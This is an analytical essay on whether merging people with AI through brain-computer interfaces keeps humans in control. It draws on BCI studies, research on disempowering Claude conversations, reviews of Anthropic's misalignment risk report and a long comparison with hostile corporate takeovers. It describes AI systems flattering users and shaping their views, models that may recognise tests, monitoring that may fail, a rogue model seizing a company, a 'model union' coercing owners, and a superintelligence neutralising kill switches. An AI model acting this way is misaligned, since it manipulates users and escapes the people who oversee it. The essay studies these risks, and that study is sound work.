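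The copilot can help because people's actions are predictable. EEG signals are weak and noisy, but as Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* explains, everyday actions such as picking things up have goals and follow patterns. If an arm is drifting towards a red block, its user probably wants to reach the block, and software that guesses this can finish the movement.

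A simplified calculation, which isn't the copilot's actual method, shows how such a guess can compete with the user. Suppose that from the position of the arm, the software thinks it nine times as likely that the user wants block A as block B. The user actually wants B. Their brain signals are three times as likely from someone who wants B as from someone who wants A. The software combines the two:

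odds of A to B = (9 to 1) × (1 to 3) = 3 to 1

So the arm goes to A, with 75% confidence, although the brain signals favoured B. The user can still get B if the software waits for more signals. A second independent reading of the same strength would make the odds even, and a third would tip them to B. If the software had started with 99% confidence in A, the user would need five readings in total. The software's designers decide whether it waits that long.

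This arrangement works very well for typical wishes and less well for unusual ones. Someone who normally takes the red block but wants the blue one today has to insist, and for longer the better the software predicts their habits. A merged person whose machine part had been learning their habits for twenty years might find it harder to change how they live than to continue as before.

The copilot still increased the participant's influence, because without it the participant couldn't move the blocks at all. The researchers had picked the blocks and places at random, so the copilot couldn't have learned the right ones in advance. The participant supplied the choice, which for the first of four blocks is only two bits of information, and the copilot supplied nearly all the skill. This is good evidence that a human part can direct a machine part that does most of the work. But the copilot could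 only hit targets and move blocks, and it had no other goal that could compete with the participant's. The machine part of a merged mind would have far more room to pursue other goals.

Engineers can divide the work between user and machine in many ways. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes devices ranging from those that only pass sensor information to the user to those that are semi-autonomous. Eighteen of the papers it covers (27%) explicitly discuss shared control, mainly for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and semi-autonomous navigation. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* reports on a system in which several users coordinate several robots, either by steering them directly or by setting a goal. Giving the machine more of the work reduced the users' workload without making the task less accurate.

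*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users preferred to have more control even though highly autonomous systems could outperform direct control by the brain. This gives some hope that customers will insist on keeping a say. But it is much harder for people to notice that their own opinion has changed than to see a robotic arm reach for the wrong block.

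### Whether AI changes what people want

Evidence on this comes from ordinary conversations with AI, without implants. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic when they did the research. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

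Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead this person to believe the forest is worthless scrub. Or the person might know the facts and care about the forest, but be pressured during the conversation, without noticing, into concluding that economic needs come first. Or they might keep their values and understand the facts, but ask the AI to write their public comment because they are short of time, and submit something that doesn't express their view. All three could happen to a merged person, and the last would be especially easy if the machine part acted on a wish before the person had finished forming it.

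Severe cases were rare. According to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, and about 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort their actions. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the research, gives a rate of about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, these rates come to roughly 1,150, 250 and 700 respectively. Milder cases were much more common, and the problem was concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health.

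Some of the severe cases look like a crude form of merging. Users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and Claude supplied the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending. The users appeared to send the messages with little or no change and came straight back for the next instruction. Others addressed the AI as "Master" and asked permission for basic daily decisions. A few later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me".

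Most of the figures measure potential harm, because researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what the user did next or valued beforehand. The figures also can't establish that Claude changed anyone's opinion, since people who already believed a conspiracy theory may have sought agreement. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to assistants with different leanings and compare their views afterwards. Sharma and colleagues did find users who adopted and then acted on conspiracy theories the AI had endorsed, which is stronger evidence than the rates alone.

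The rates probably miss some of what matters for merging. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* asked how to score good advice that slowly weakens a person's habit of deciding for themselves, and suspected that such cases might even be the majority. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as a loss of power only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to know what they value or to act on it. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has not lost power by this definition. The habit of making one's own decisions, however, looks like a skill people need for those purposes.

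Frequency of contact also matters. If a merged person's day contained the equivalent of 50 conversations, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean one severe case about every 26 days. The real cases weren't spread evenly, so many people might never have one while a vulnerable person might have one every week. The machine part would also be present when the person thought about the personal subjects where the problem was worst.

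Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores an AI's answers during training. Although its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the disempowering answer higher. Conversations with potential for disempowerment also appeared to become more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the cause is uncertain and may be a change in who was giving feedback.

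If developers train the machine part on its user's immediate reactions, it will learn to produce whatever the user likes at the time. A brain interface would supply those reactions constantly and in great detail. In Bashkansky's scenario, the system responds to a flicker of annoyance at a paragraph. A system that learned from millions of such reactions might become very good at preventing annoyance, and the easiest way to do that is often to agree with the user.

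Sharma and colleagues warn that in the extreme case people might become mere "substrates" through which AI lives. They also expect people to compete with human-AI teams before competing with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output no longer reflects human values, important work could drift away from those values even though every team still includes a human. The same could happen among merged people, and each of them would sincerely report being in charge.

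### What anyone could certify today

If the machine part's aims matter this much, a careful buyer would want someone to check them before the surgery. The closest existing check is the safety case an AI company makes for its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affected all their behaviour. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

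Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review, published in October, was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

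The main reason for thinking the risk low was that the machine's abilities were limited. That is reasonable reassurance about a chatbot but almost none about merging, because people are supposed to merge with machines far more capable than themselves. Someone deciding whether to merge would need evidence about the machine part's aims, and the reviewers found that evidence weak.

Some of Anthropic's safeguards wouldn't transfer to a merged mind either. The company runs models in closed computing environments, monitors what they do and reviews changes to code. A closed environment can't contain a device whose purpose is to send signals to a brain. Monitoring a merged mind would mean recording the person's thoughts, which many people would refuse, and reviewers would have to decide which of those thoughts came from the machine.

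Testing would also be harder. The limitations listed in the report include the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some models are misaligned only in particular contexts that are hard to find. No tester can reproduce the context of thirty years inside one person's head. In Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company admits that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and notes that a model that handles a first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

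Giving outsiders more access helps, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If experts with that much data can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold set by its own maker, nobody is close to certifying that the machine part of a merged mind shares a particular person's values.

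### Whether merging replaces alignment

Connecting a human brain to a separately built AI can't replace alignment, because it requires the AI to be aligned already. Before connecting, a person would have to know everything about the AI's aims that the owner of an ordinary AI would want to know. They would also have to know how it behaves when it can read their reactions and perhaps alter them.

Augmentation comes closer to being a replacement because it starts with human motives instead of having to build them. But it swaps the problem of giving a machine good values for that of keeping a person's values good through changes nobody has ever made. Careful uploads might solve that problem, but they would probably arrive too late to be useful. Even if an upload is still the same person, uploading would secure only the values of the people chosen for it.

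Merging could help modestly with alignment. A brain interface might give an AI information about wishes that a person finds hard to put into words, and the copilot study shows that even a noisy signal can direct a capable machine. This helps only if the AI treats the signal as evidence of what the person wants on reflection. If it treats the signal as a score to maximise, a faster connection makes matters worse. Which it does depends on how it was trained, so its makers have to align it before anyone connects it to a brain. If the human and machine parts still had different aims, they would have to bargain over how to weigh them, and an unaligned machine would be a poor bargaining partner.

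## What a corporate takeover does to those who held the company before

When two companies combine, people with different aims also have to share one organisation. Companies combine in public and under written terms, and sometimes go to court over it, so outsiders can often find out who gained control, who lost it and what the losers received in exchange.

In an agreed merger, the boards of two companies negotiate terms and ask their shareholders to approve them. Usually one company is plainly the buyer and pays extra for control. In a "merger of equals", the boards say that neither company is taking over the other. Shareholders on both sides typically swap their shares for shares in the combined company, and the two management teams divide the top posts. In a hostile takeover, the target company's board refuses the offer, and the buyer appeals directly to the target's shareholders.

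### How a buyer gets past the board

Shareholders own a company, but the directors they elect control it and appoint its managers. A hostile buyer must therefore either buy the shareholders' shares or win their votes.

The buyer makes a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares at a stated price by a deadline. Once the buyer has a majority, it elects directors who favour the deal, and the new board arranges a merger that pays off the remaining shareholders in cash, even if they would rather have stayed, according to vLex's *An Investor Overview Of Hostile Takeovers In The United States*. Shareholders get some time to think, because a hostile offer must stay open for at least 20 business days. Since April 2026, an all-cash offer that both boards have agreed to can close after 10, according to Ishii, Schnell and Anthony in *7 Key Questions About SEC's Faster Tender Offer Path*.

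To get the votes, the buyer starts a proxy fight, asking the other shareholders to elect its candidates to the board. This costs much less than buying a majority, but the buyer has to persuade shareholders who may be content with the current directors.

The investor Kirk Kerkorian tried both methods on the carmaker Chrysler. He never controlled the company, but his threat to take control changed how it spent its money. *Tracinda Corporation v. DaimlerChrysler AG*, a 2005 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, recounts the campaign. Kerkorian's company, Tracinda, bought about 9.9% of Chrysler's shares in 1990. In 1994 he threatened legal action unless the board paid shareholders more, and Chrysler announced a $1 billion share repurchase and raised its dividend by 60%. In 1995 he offered $55 a share for the whole company. The board refused the same day, and he soon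 dropped the bid because he couldn't raise the money. He then bought more shares, hired Chrysler's former finance chief to criticise its management, and prepared a proxy fight. Under a settlement in February 1996, Kerkorian agreed to keep his holding below 13.5%, and Chrysler nominated his representative to its board and promised to buy back more than $3 billion of shares over two years.

### How boards defend themselves

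Kerkorian had also demanded that Chrysler drop its poison pill. Under this defence, if anyone acquires more than a set fraction of the company without the board's approval, every other shareholder gets the right to buy new shares cheaply.

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and a hostile buyer acquires 20 of them. A poison pill lets the other holders buy one new share at $5 for each of the 80 they own. If they all do, the company has 180 shares and is worth $1,400, its original $1,000 plus the $400 they paid. Each share is then worth about $7.78. The buyer's stake drops from 20% to 11% of the votes and loses about $44 in value, which the other shareholders gain, so few buyers would trigger a pill on purpose.

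A buyer can get around a poison pill by stopping just below the ownership limit that triggers it and winning a proxy fight, because the new directors can cancel the pill. A staggered board slows this down, since shareholders elect only a third of the directors each year and the buyer has to win at two annual meetings to get a majority. Few buyers can keep their financing in place for that long.

The main court rulings on these defences come from Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate. In *Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court*, Thompson (2025) treats three of them, from 1985 and 1986, as a trilogy. The earliest case, *Unocal*, began when Mesa Petroleum, which owned 13% of the oil company Unocal, offered $54 a share in cash for another 37%. Mesa planned to give the remaining shareholders junk bonds (LexPlug, *Unocal Corporation v. Mesa Petroleum Co*).

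An offer of this kind can pressure people into selling even if they think the price is too low. Shareholders might believe, for example, that Unocal is worth $60 a share and the bonds only $45. If enough others sell, a shareholder who refused gets the bonds, worth $45 to them, instead of $54. If too few sell, the offer fails and everyone keeps their shares, including those who tried to sell. So each shareholder does best by accepting, though all of them would prefer the offer to fail.

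Unocal's board responded by offering to buy back 50 million shares from shareholders other than Mesa at $72 each, 57% above the market price. The Los Angeles Times' *Delaware High Court Hands Unocal Major Victory in Mesa Fight* reported that the Delaware Supreme Court allowed this. Under the court's test, directors must have reasonable grounds to believe that a bid endangers the company, and their defence must be reasonable in relation to the threat. The court upheld the poison pill in *Moran* later in 1985, and held in *Revlon* in 1986 that directors who are selling control of a company must seek the best price for shareholders.

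The court has kept this framework. According to *The New Unocal*, in 2023 it made a stricter standard for boards that interfere with shareholders' votes part of the *Unocal* test. Some states went further in protecting companies. *Are Hostile Takeovers Different?* describes an Indiana law on large share purchases that the US Supreme Court upheld in 1987 and other states then copied. Under *Unocal*, directors may consider a bid's effect on workers, but workers can't force them to.

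### What each group keeps

Shareholders usually gain from the sale. Shares in Trans World Airlines (TWA), which the investor Carl Icahn took over in 1985, traded at $8 before he began buying. He paid $20 on average and $24 at the end, so the average seller received two and a half times the old price. Most buyers pay a much smaller premium. Shareholders who sell for cash give up their votes and any share of later profits.

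Managers are more likely to lose their posts, since a hostile buyer often wants the company in order to run it differently. Even an agreed merger can displace most of a company's top executives. Of the eight Chrysler executives who joined the management board of DaimlerChrysler in 1998, only one was still there about five years later. Senior managers usually receive a payout when they leave, however. Chrysler's chairman, Robert Eaton, would have received about $24 million if the company had dismissed him within two years of the merger.

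Workers and suppliers keep whatever they have in writing, such as a union agreement or a supply contract, for as long as it lasts. But much of what they count on is unwritten. A young engineer accepts low pay because older engineers at the firm earn well and rarely lose their jobs. A supplier builds a plant that can serve only one customer because that customer has always renewed its orders. No court will enforce these understandings, and a new owner never agreed to them.

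### Whether workers pay for the premium

In the 1980s, many economists took the rise in a target's share price as a measure of how much a takeover improved the company. Shleifer and Summers argued in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988) that much of the gain might instead come from breaking unwritten promises.

They illustrate the importance of the wage bill with an imagined company that has sales of $100 a year and spends $70 on wages and $20 on materials. Its profit is $10, and with a cost of capital of 10% it is worth $100. If a new owner cuts wages by 5%, profit rises to $13.50 and the company is worth $135, a gain of 35%. If the old managers had instead been putting half of all profits into projects worth only half what they cost, ending that policy would produce a gain of only about 25%. Small changes in pay can matter more to the share price than large improvements in management.

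Existing managers could cut wages too, so Shleifer and Summers had to explain why a takeover would be needed. They suggested that shareholders benefit from appointing managers who keep their word, because workers will then learn skills useful only at that company and suppliers will build special equipment for it. Someone who has spent 30 years rising through a company with other people's help is likely to feel bound by promises to them. Some of these promises later become expensive. The managers won't break them, but a buyer can remove the managers, break the promises and share the gain with the shareholders who sold.

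Their main evidence is TWA, where Icahn cut labour costs sharply:

| Group | Number of workers | Average yearly cost before | Approximate cut | Estimated saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3,000 | $90,000 | 30% | $100 million |
| Machinists | 9,000 | $38,000 | 15% | $50 million |
| Flight attendants | 6,000 | $35,000 | $10,000 each | $60 million |

Shleifer and Summers rounded the total to $200 million a year and valued it at $800 million, using a high discount rate of 25% because TWA was a risky investment. In return, workers received shares and a profit share worth under $200 million, so they lost about $600 million. Icahn had paid shareholders a premium of $300 million to $400 million, so the workers lost at least one and a half times what the shareholders gained from it. The figure for the saving on pilots looks somewhat high, since 30% of their pay is $81 million, but the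 lower figure would barely change the result.

The TWA takeover is good evidence that workers can pay for a premium, but it doesn't support the theory about trustworthy managers. Shleifer and Summers conceded that TWA's managers got on badly with the workforce and apparently fought Icahn to save their own jobs. They also suspected that the airline became more efficient.

People who have no dealings with the buyer can lose as well. After takeovers of the steelmaker Youngstown Sheet and Tube, more than 6,000 of its workers lost their jobs between 1977 and 1979. The median price of a used home in the area fell by 23% in 1981, while the national median rose slightly. If that fall applied to all the area's houses, their owners lost over $1 billion, none of which went to the steelmaker's shareholders. Other local mills were also laying people off, so the takeovers caused only part of these losses.

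In a reply printed with the chapter, the economist Bengt Holmstrom accepted that share prices can mislead but doubted Shleifer and Summers's explanation. He argued that shareholders who appoint trustworthy managers can also dismiss them when promises become costly, without sharing the gain with a raider. He thought it more likely that managers overpay workers to avoid conflict and can't suddenly become tough after years of giving in, whereas a raider arrives with a reputation for toughness. Another respondent, Oliver Williamson, noted that wage cuts tended to come in industries such as airlines, where deregulation had just let in new competitors. The high wages may therefore have depended on weak competition that was ending anyway. If so, customers would eventually gain through lower fares. Williamson's explanation predicts a larger fall in consumer prices than Shleifer and Summers's does,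 which researchers could test.

Broader evidence from the time gives the critics some support. In a thesis on hostile takeovers, Bhide (1988) found only two significant consequences: buyers broke up companies that had expanded into unrelated businesses, and some businesses passed from public to private ownership. The analysis suggested both were good for the economy. Even so, a premium can't prove that a takeover created wealth, as Shleifer and Summers argued, because someone else may have lost as much as the shareholders gained.

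### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Unwritten promises matter because nobody can write a contract that covers everything. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of ownership on this fact. In their view, owning an asset means having the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open, which is called residual control. This right affects who is willing to invest in a relationship.

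Suppose a supplier could spend $6 million learning to make better doors for a carmaker, and the improvement would be worth $10 million to the two companies together. They can't describe the improvement in advance, so they would have to bargain over it afterwards, and they would split the gains from cooperating equally. If the carmaker owns the factory, the supplier can't use its new skill without a deal. The supplier would get $5 million, less than the $6 million cost, so it doesn't invest.

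Now suppose the supplier owns the factory and could earn $8 million from the improvement by selling to other carmakers. A deal with the original carmaker adds only $2 million. The supplier gets $8 million plus half of the extra, or $9 million, so the investment is worthwhile. Ownership helps because the supplier can sell to other carmakers if bargaining fails. But it also weakens the carmaker's position and its incentive to invest, so under the theory, the side whose investment matters more should own the factory.

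A takeover leaves the written contracts in place but transfers residual control, which is the right to decide whatever the contracts don't cover. Workers who have spent years learning one company's methods have only the old managers' word that they will be rewarded for it, and someone else decides what happens next.

### Daimler and Chrysler

Chrysler and the German carmaker Daimler-Benz, which announced their merger in May 1998, agreed in writing on how to share power. Eaton and Jürgen Schrempp, the head of Daimler-Benz, would lead the company together for three years. On the supervisory board, which appoints the managers, each company would name five of the ten shareholder representatives. Daimler-Benz would start with ten seats on the management board and Chrysler with eight. The new company, DaimlerChrysler, would have headquarters in both countries and use English as its official language.

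The document Chrysler sent its shareholders called the deal a "merger of equals" at least 13 times without defining the term. It also stated, in a separate paragraph, that the agreement had "no provision that would bar governance changes" after the merger. Shareholders approved the deal with 97% of the votes cast.

Chrysler's shareholders received 42% of the new company's shares. Deutsche Welle's *DaimlerChrysler Turns Five* values Daimler at about €53 billion and Chrysler at €32 billion at the time of the merger, so Chrysler supplied roughly 38% of the total. On those figures, its shareholders got about 12% more than they put in. Chrysler's bankers had judged the terms fair on the basis that nobody was buying control.

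Chrysler's executives lost power quickly. In October 1999 the management board shrank to 14 members, five of them from Chrysler. Eaton retired in March 2000, well before his three years were up. That November, after Chrysler lost about $500 million in a quarter, Schrempp dismissed James Holden, its most senior remaining executive, and replaced him with Dieter Zetsche of Daimler.

By then Schrempp had told the Financial Times that having Chrysler as a mere division "was always the structure I wanted". He said everyone on Chrysler's side would have refused the deal if he had told them earlier. In a 1998 presentation he had called the combination "a clear negotiation success for Daimler-Benz", according to the Los Angeles Times' *CEO Calls Daimler, Chrysler Move a Success*.

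Kerkorian, who had supported the merger, sued through Tracinda, arguing that shareholders would have demanded a premium for control if they had known the deal was a takeover. Other shareholders brought similar claims and settled, and PLANSPONSOR reported that DaimlerChrysler would seek $220 million of the cost from its insurers. Tracinda went to trial and lost. In 2007 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision in *In Re: Daimler*. The judges reasoned that the agreement had fixed only the initial membership of the management board, which the companies had honored, and that after the merger closed there were no longer two separate companies to nominate members. They concluded that the shareholders had received no false statement, whatever Schrempp had secretly intended.

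Chrysler's people had also helped bring about many of the changes. Eaton recommended dismissing one Chrysler colleague, and all the former Chrysler directors on the supervisory board supported the changes to the management board. They still had half the shareholder seats, but they now owed a duty to the whole company's shareholders, and they thought Holden was failing. Ten former Chrysler directors said they would vote for the merger again. Eaton testified that Chrysler would probably have gone bankrupt without it. Kerkorian himself admitted he wouldn't have minded Daimler's executives having firm control.

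The merger didn't last. *DaimlerChrysler Chronology* (Elfenbein, 2007) records that Kerkorian offered $4.5 billion in cash for Chrysler in April 2007. The next month DaimlerChrysler agreed to sell 80% of it to Cerberus, a private equity firm, for $7.4 billion.

### What protected people

Courts protected people mainly by enforcing their written agreements. Chrysler's negotiators could have asked for lasting rights over appointments, with a penalty for violating them. Daimler might have refused, though, and the judges doubted that a permanent quota would be workable or lawful. Without such terms, the phrase "merger of equals" gave shareholders nothing to enforce after the deal closed.

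Shleifer and Summers point out that if breaking promises to workers takes no special skill, many buyers can do it, and competition between them will raise the price and pass most of the gain to the shareholders who sell. Workers gain less from a rival bidder, even a friendly one. After Laurence Tisch rescued the broadcaster CBS from a hostile bid, he dismissed hundreds of its employees.

Cash protects sellers from whatever the new owners do later. TWA's shareholders kept their $24 a share however badly Icahn ran the airline. Chrysler's shareholders instead received shares in DaimlerChrysler, and those who held on saw the price fall from about €100 to about €30 within five years.

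Shareholders could have sold at any time, however, which limited the harm that bad management could do to them. Similarly, the contracts of Chrysler's top executives let them resign for "good reason" if Daimler broke the terms on sharing power. Workers can leave too, but their experience may be worth much less elsewhere. A TWA flight attendant earned about $35,000, while a newcomer started at $18,000. The flight attendants never reached an agreement with Icahn, and within three months he had replaced about 2,500 of the 6,000. The pilots accepted a large pay cut but got a written promise of no layoffs, presumably because 3,000 pilots would have been much harder to replace.

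## Applying the takeover comparison to an intelligence explosion

Nobody seems to have published the comparison between merging and a hostile takeover as a full argument. Reconstructed, it has three premises:

1. When a weak party combines with a much stronger one, it keeps only what something outside the deal enforces, whatever the two sides call the deal.
2. A person who merges with a superintelligence is the weak party in such a combination.
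3. After an intelligence explosion, nothing outside the merged mind could enforce terms against its machine part.

If all three are true, merging is effectively a takeover, and the human part keeps no guarantee over outcomes. The machine part might still treat the human part well, but it could stop whenever it chose.

Takeovers affect managers, shareholders and workers very differently, so the prediction for merged people depends on which of these the human part resembles.

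### The human part as a manager

Managers have power because they run the company, and a buyer keeps them only while they seem better than their replacements. By the bottleneck argument, the human part of a human-machine system in this position would make fewer and fewer of the decisions as the machine part improved.

Something like this may be starting in AI companies. *A model of the final phase* predicts that AIs will take over more and more of the management of the companies that own them. A 2026 essay, *machine organizations*, describes three ways this could happen. A rogue model could seize control against the wishes of many people at the company. A board could openly appoint a model as chief executive. Or the chief executive could stay on and keep meeting important outsiders, while a model handled the correspondence, planned the strategy and prepared for the meetings. In that case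 the staff would approve the model's work without seriously checking it, because their changes would be more likely to add mistakes than to remove them.

Only the rogue model's seizure of power is hostile. The quiet handover most resembles a merger, because nothing changes on the outside. By the essay's rough count, machines supplied half of the research time at OpenAI in June and over three quarters soon afterwards, though an hour of machine time isn't really comparable with an hour of a researcher's. Customers had no reason to notice the change, and a merged person's friends might not notice one either.

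*Human Indignity* (2018) suggests an extreme version of this idea, in which companies run by AI could use human figureheads and might one day control their bodies through brain-computer interfaces, turning them into "meat avatars". The human and the machine would then be literally merged, with the human serving as the company's spokesperson.

If the human part of a merged system is like a manager after a hostile takeover, it should lose power before it loses its title. Engineers could look for this by recording which part prevailed when the two initially wanted different things. If disagreements became rare, the record would be hard to interpret, because the machine part might have either learned what the person wants or changed what the person wants.

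### The human part as a shareholder

Shareholders can keep their share of a company without doing any work for it, which a living brain can't do by itself. Suppose the human part and the machine part each start with 1 unit of computing capacity. The machine part's capacity doubles every year and the human part's stays the same. After ten years the machine part has 2^10, or 1,024, units, and the human share is:

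1 / (1 + 1,024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose the human part owns its half as an investment, earns the same return as the machine part and reinvests all of it. Its stake also doubles every year, so it still has 50% after ten years. Many arrangements would fall somewhere in between:

| Yearly growth of the human part's stake | Share after 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
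| 50% | 43% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 49% | 37% | 26% |
| 99% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that everyone would earn equal returns. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, and everyone has about equally good AI investment advice, everyone's capital grows at the same rate and the distribution of wealth stays roughly fixed.

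In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel list what it would take for everyone's share of wealth to stay constant. Everyone would have to face the same tax rate, suffer no shocks to their wealth, save the same fraction of their income and earn the same return on it. They expect the richest people to save more than average and to earn higher returns, partly because some of the best investments are open only to large investors. In a merged mind, the human part would probably save less than the machine part, because people want holidays, gardens and presents for their children, while a machine part that aimed at growth could reinvest everything.

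The blogger Beren (2024) is more pessimistic in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* and points to the landowning aristocracy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but within 100 to 200 years they were at best a minor force. Their capital was land, while the growth was in factories and railways. They couldn't easily tell how much a factory was worth to the person who wanted to build it, so they couldn't capture the whole gain in rent.

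Beren argues that owners would have to capture all the value of a growing economy to keep their share of it. If 1% leaks to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share after n rounds is 0.99^n, which is about half after 69 rounds. Beren thinks incumbents capture less than half the value. At exactly half, this formula leaves them 0.1% after ten rounds, the same share as a brain that never grows while total wealth doubles each round. The formula exaggerates the loss, because newcomers take part of only the new wealth. If wealth doubles in each round and owners keep half of the return on what they have, their share is multiplied by 0.75 each time. Ten rounds still leave them only about 6%, and faster growth makes the rounds shorter.

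A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* replied that aristocrats were individuals, some of whom became industrialists and profited greatly. Advocates of merging could fairly cite this example, since they recommend joining the new economy instead of collecting rent from it. But a living brain can't become as good at thinking as a superintelligence, whereas an aristocrat could learn to run a factory as well as anyone else. Beren accepts that people might live far better than they do now even as their share of the economy approached zero.

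All these calculations assume that property rights will continue to hold. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi objects that they assume humans will remain the main owners and everyone will respect private property at any scale. Zvi quotes Yudkowsky, who compares such a claim of ownership to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Zvi adds that humans could lose nearly everything even without theft, because if AIs may own capital, those that aim for the highest returns will get them and outgrow everyone else.

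The human share might not fall to zero. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a later Forethought essay, Trammell notes that some goods are "human-intrinsic", such as a concert whose audience wants human performers even if robots would play just as well. An unmerged musician could keep selling tickets, but it is less clear that audiences would pay extra for a performer whose fingers a machine was guiding.

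### The human part as a worker

Workers rely on unwritten promises that a new owner can break. The human part of a merged mind would rely on many such promises. Suppose a man merges on the understanding that the machine part will consult him about anything important. Over ten years he lets his own skills lapse and tells the machine part everything he knows. Then the machine part, or the company that updates it, starts to count fewer things as important. This breaks no written term, since nobody defined "important", and he is much less able to manage alone than before he merged.

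The merged human also has little to bargain with. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that replacing human labour with AI reduces society's incentives to care about people. Workers can bargain by threatening to strike because somebody needs their work, but the human part of a merged system has no such leverage if it contributes nothing.

*machine organizations* suggests that the positions could even be reversed, with the machine as the worker who has all the leverage. The essay argues that most of the power in AI companies now belongs to their employees, who can stop working at any time. In November 2023, many of OpenAI's employees used that power to side with Altman against the board. Once models do the work, they will have this power, and a "model union" could dictate terms to the company. For example, it could dilute the investors, as a poison pill dilutes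 a hostile buyer. If a company with 100 shares issued 900 new ones to its models, an investor with 50 shares would go from owning half the company to 5%. Similarly, the human part of a merged mind might be in the position of the board, with the machine part as the staff it couldn't do without.

By default, a living brain would be most like a worker in a takeover. It would be like a shareholder only if someone recorded its stake and a court would recognise the record, so its best position is also the one that depends most on outside enforcement.

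### Whether the protections of business law carry over

In ordinary takeovers, people were protected by enforceable written terms, competition between bidders, payment in cash, and the ability to leave.

Written terms need an enforcer stronger than the parties. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that a true superintelligence might predict and neutralise any attempt to limit it, or manipulate people into cooperating, and that a "kill switch" is reassuring only while machines remain fallible. Punishment would be difficult too. As *machine organizations* points out, jailing a company's responsible officer changes nothing if that officer no longer makes the decisions. If a court jailed a merged person, it might imprison only the brain while the part that broke the law kept running in a data centre.

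AIs themselves might supply the enforcement. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs legal personhood, with ownership of their computing resources and of their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. An AI would then lose more than it gained from a violent takeover, and AIs would support the legal order because it protected them from each other as well as from people. This is a serious reply to the third premise, because a court backed by many superintelligences might be able to restrain one of them. But Zvi expects that AIs could agree to respect each other's property while taking everyone else's, as powerful groups have often done to wealthy groups without power. A merged person might be better protected than an unmerged one, since the AIs could count the machine part as one of them, but they could also protect the machine part's property and ignore the human part's.

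Competition between bidders requires more than one strong machine. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects posts from their 2008 online debate about whether a single AI project could overtake everyone else. Robin Hanson, an economist, imagined a company called UberTool whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually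 come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor can use its output to make its next improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A computer mouse makes a programmer slightly faster, whereas an AI that does AI research improves the researcher itself. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026 suggests that this loop is much tighter than Engelbart's was, though it doesn't show that one company will keep the gains. Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what would prevent a single winner, including information leaks, companies owning shares in each other, binding agreements to share the proceeds, and antitrust action. Yudkowsky also insisted that a dominant mind could be perfectly friendly, in which case a lack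 of rivals would matter much less.

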